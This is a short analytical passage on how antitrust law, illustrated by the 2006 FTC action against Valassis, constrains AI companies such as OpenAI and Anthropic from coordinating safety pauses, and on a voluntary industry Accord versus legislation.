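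Even inviting a rival to respond can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had told investors on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. Nobody alleged that the rival had agreed. An AI company that publicly offered to keep waiting for as long as its competitor did would be making a somewhat similar offer, about output rather than price. Osgood's advice to invite a response without specifying one happens to be legally safer.

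The law may therefore also explain what rivals copied. Admitting evaluators or publishing data on progress doesn't keep a product from customers, so Altman could say "we will do the same" about access with little legal risk. He couldn't have said it as freely about a six-week delay. But OpenAI could still legally have chosen another pause of its own on November 30, as it had twice before. Lost time and doubt about Anthropic's restraint would have discouraged a pause even if the companies had been allowed to coordinate.

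The Accord gives the companies a forum because they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But it is a voluntary document rather than a statute, so it can't exempt them from antitrust law. Officials could reduce the antitrust risk by stating in advance that they wouldn't challenge a particular safety agreement, or Congress could pass an exemption. Amodei prefers legislation that imposes a pace on everyone. The companies would then need to trust the regulator's ability to see what happens inside their data centres, rather than one another's gestures.
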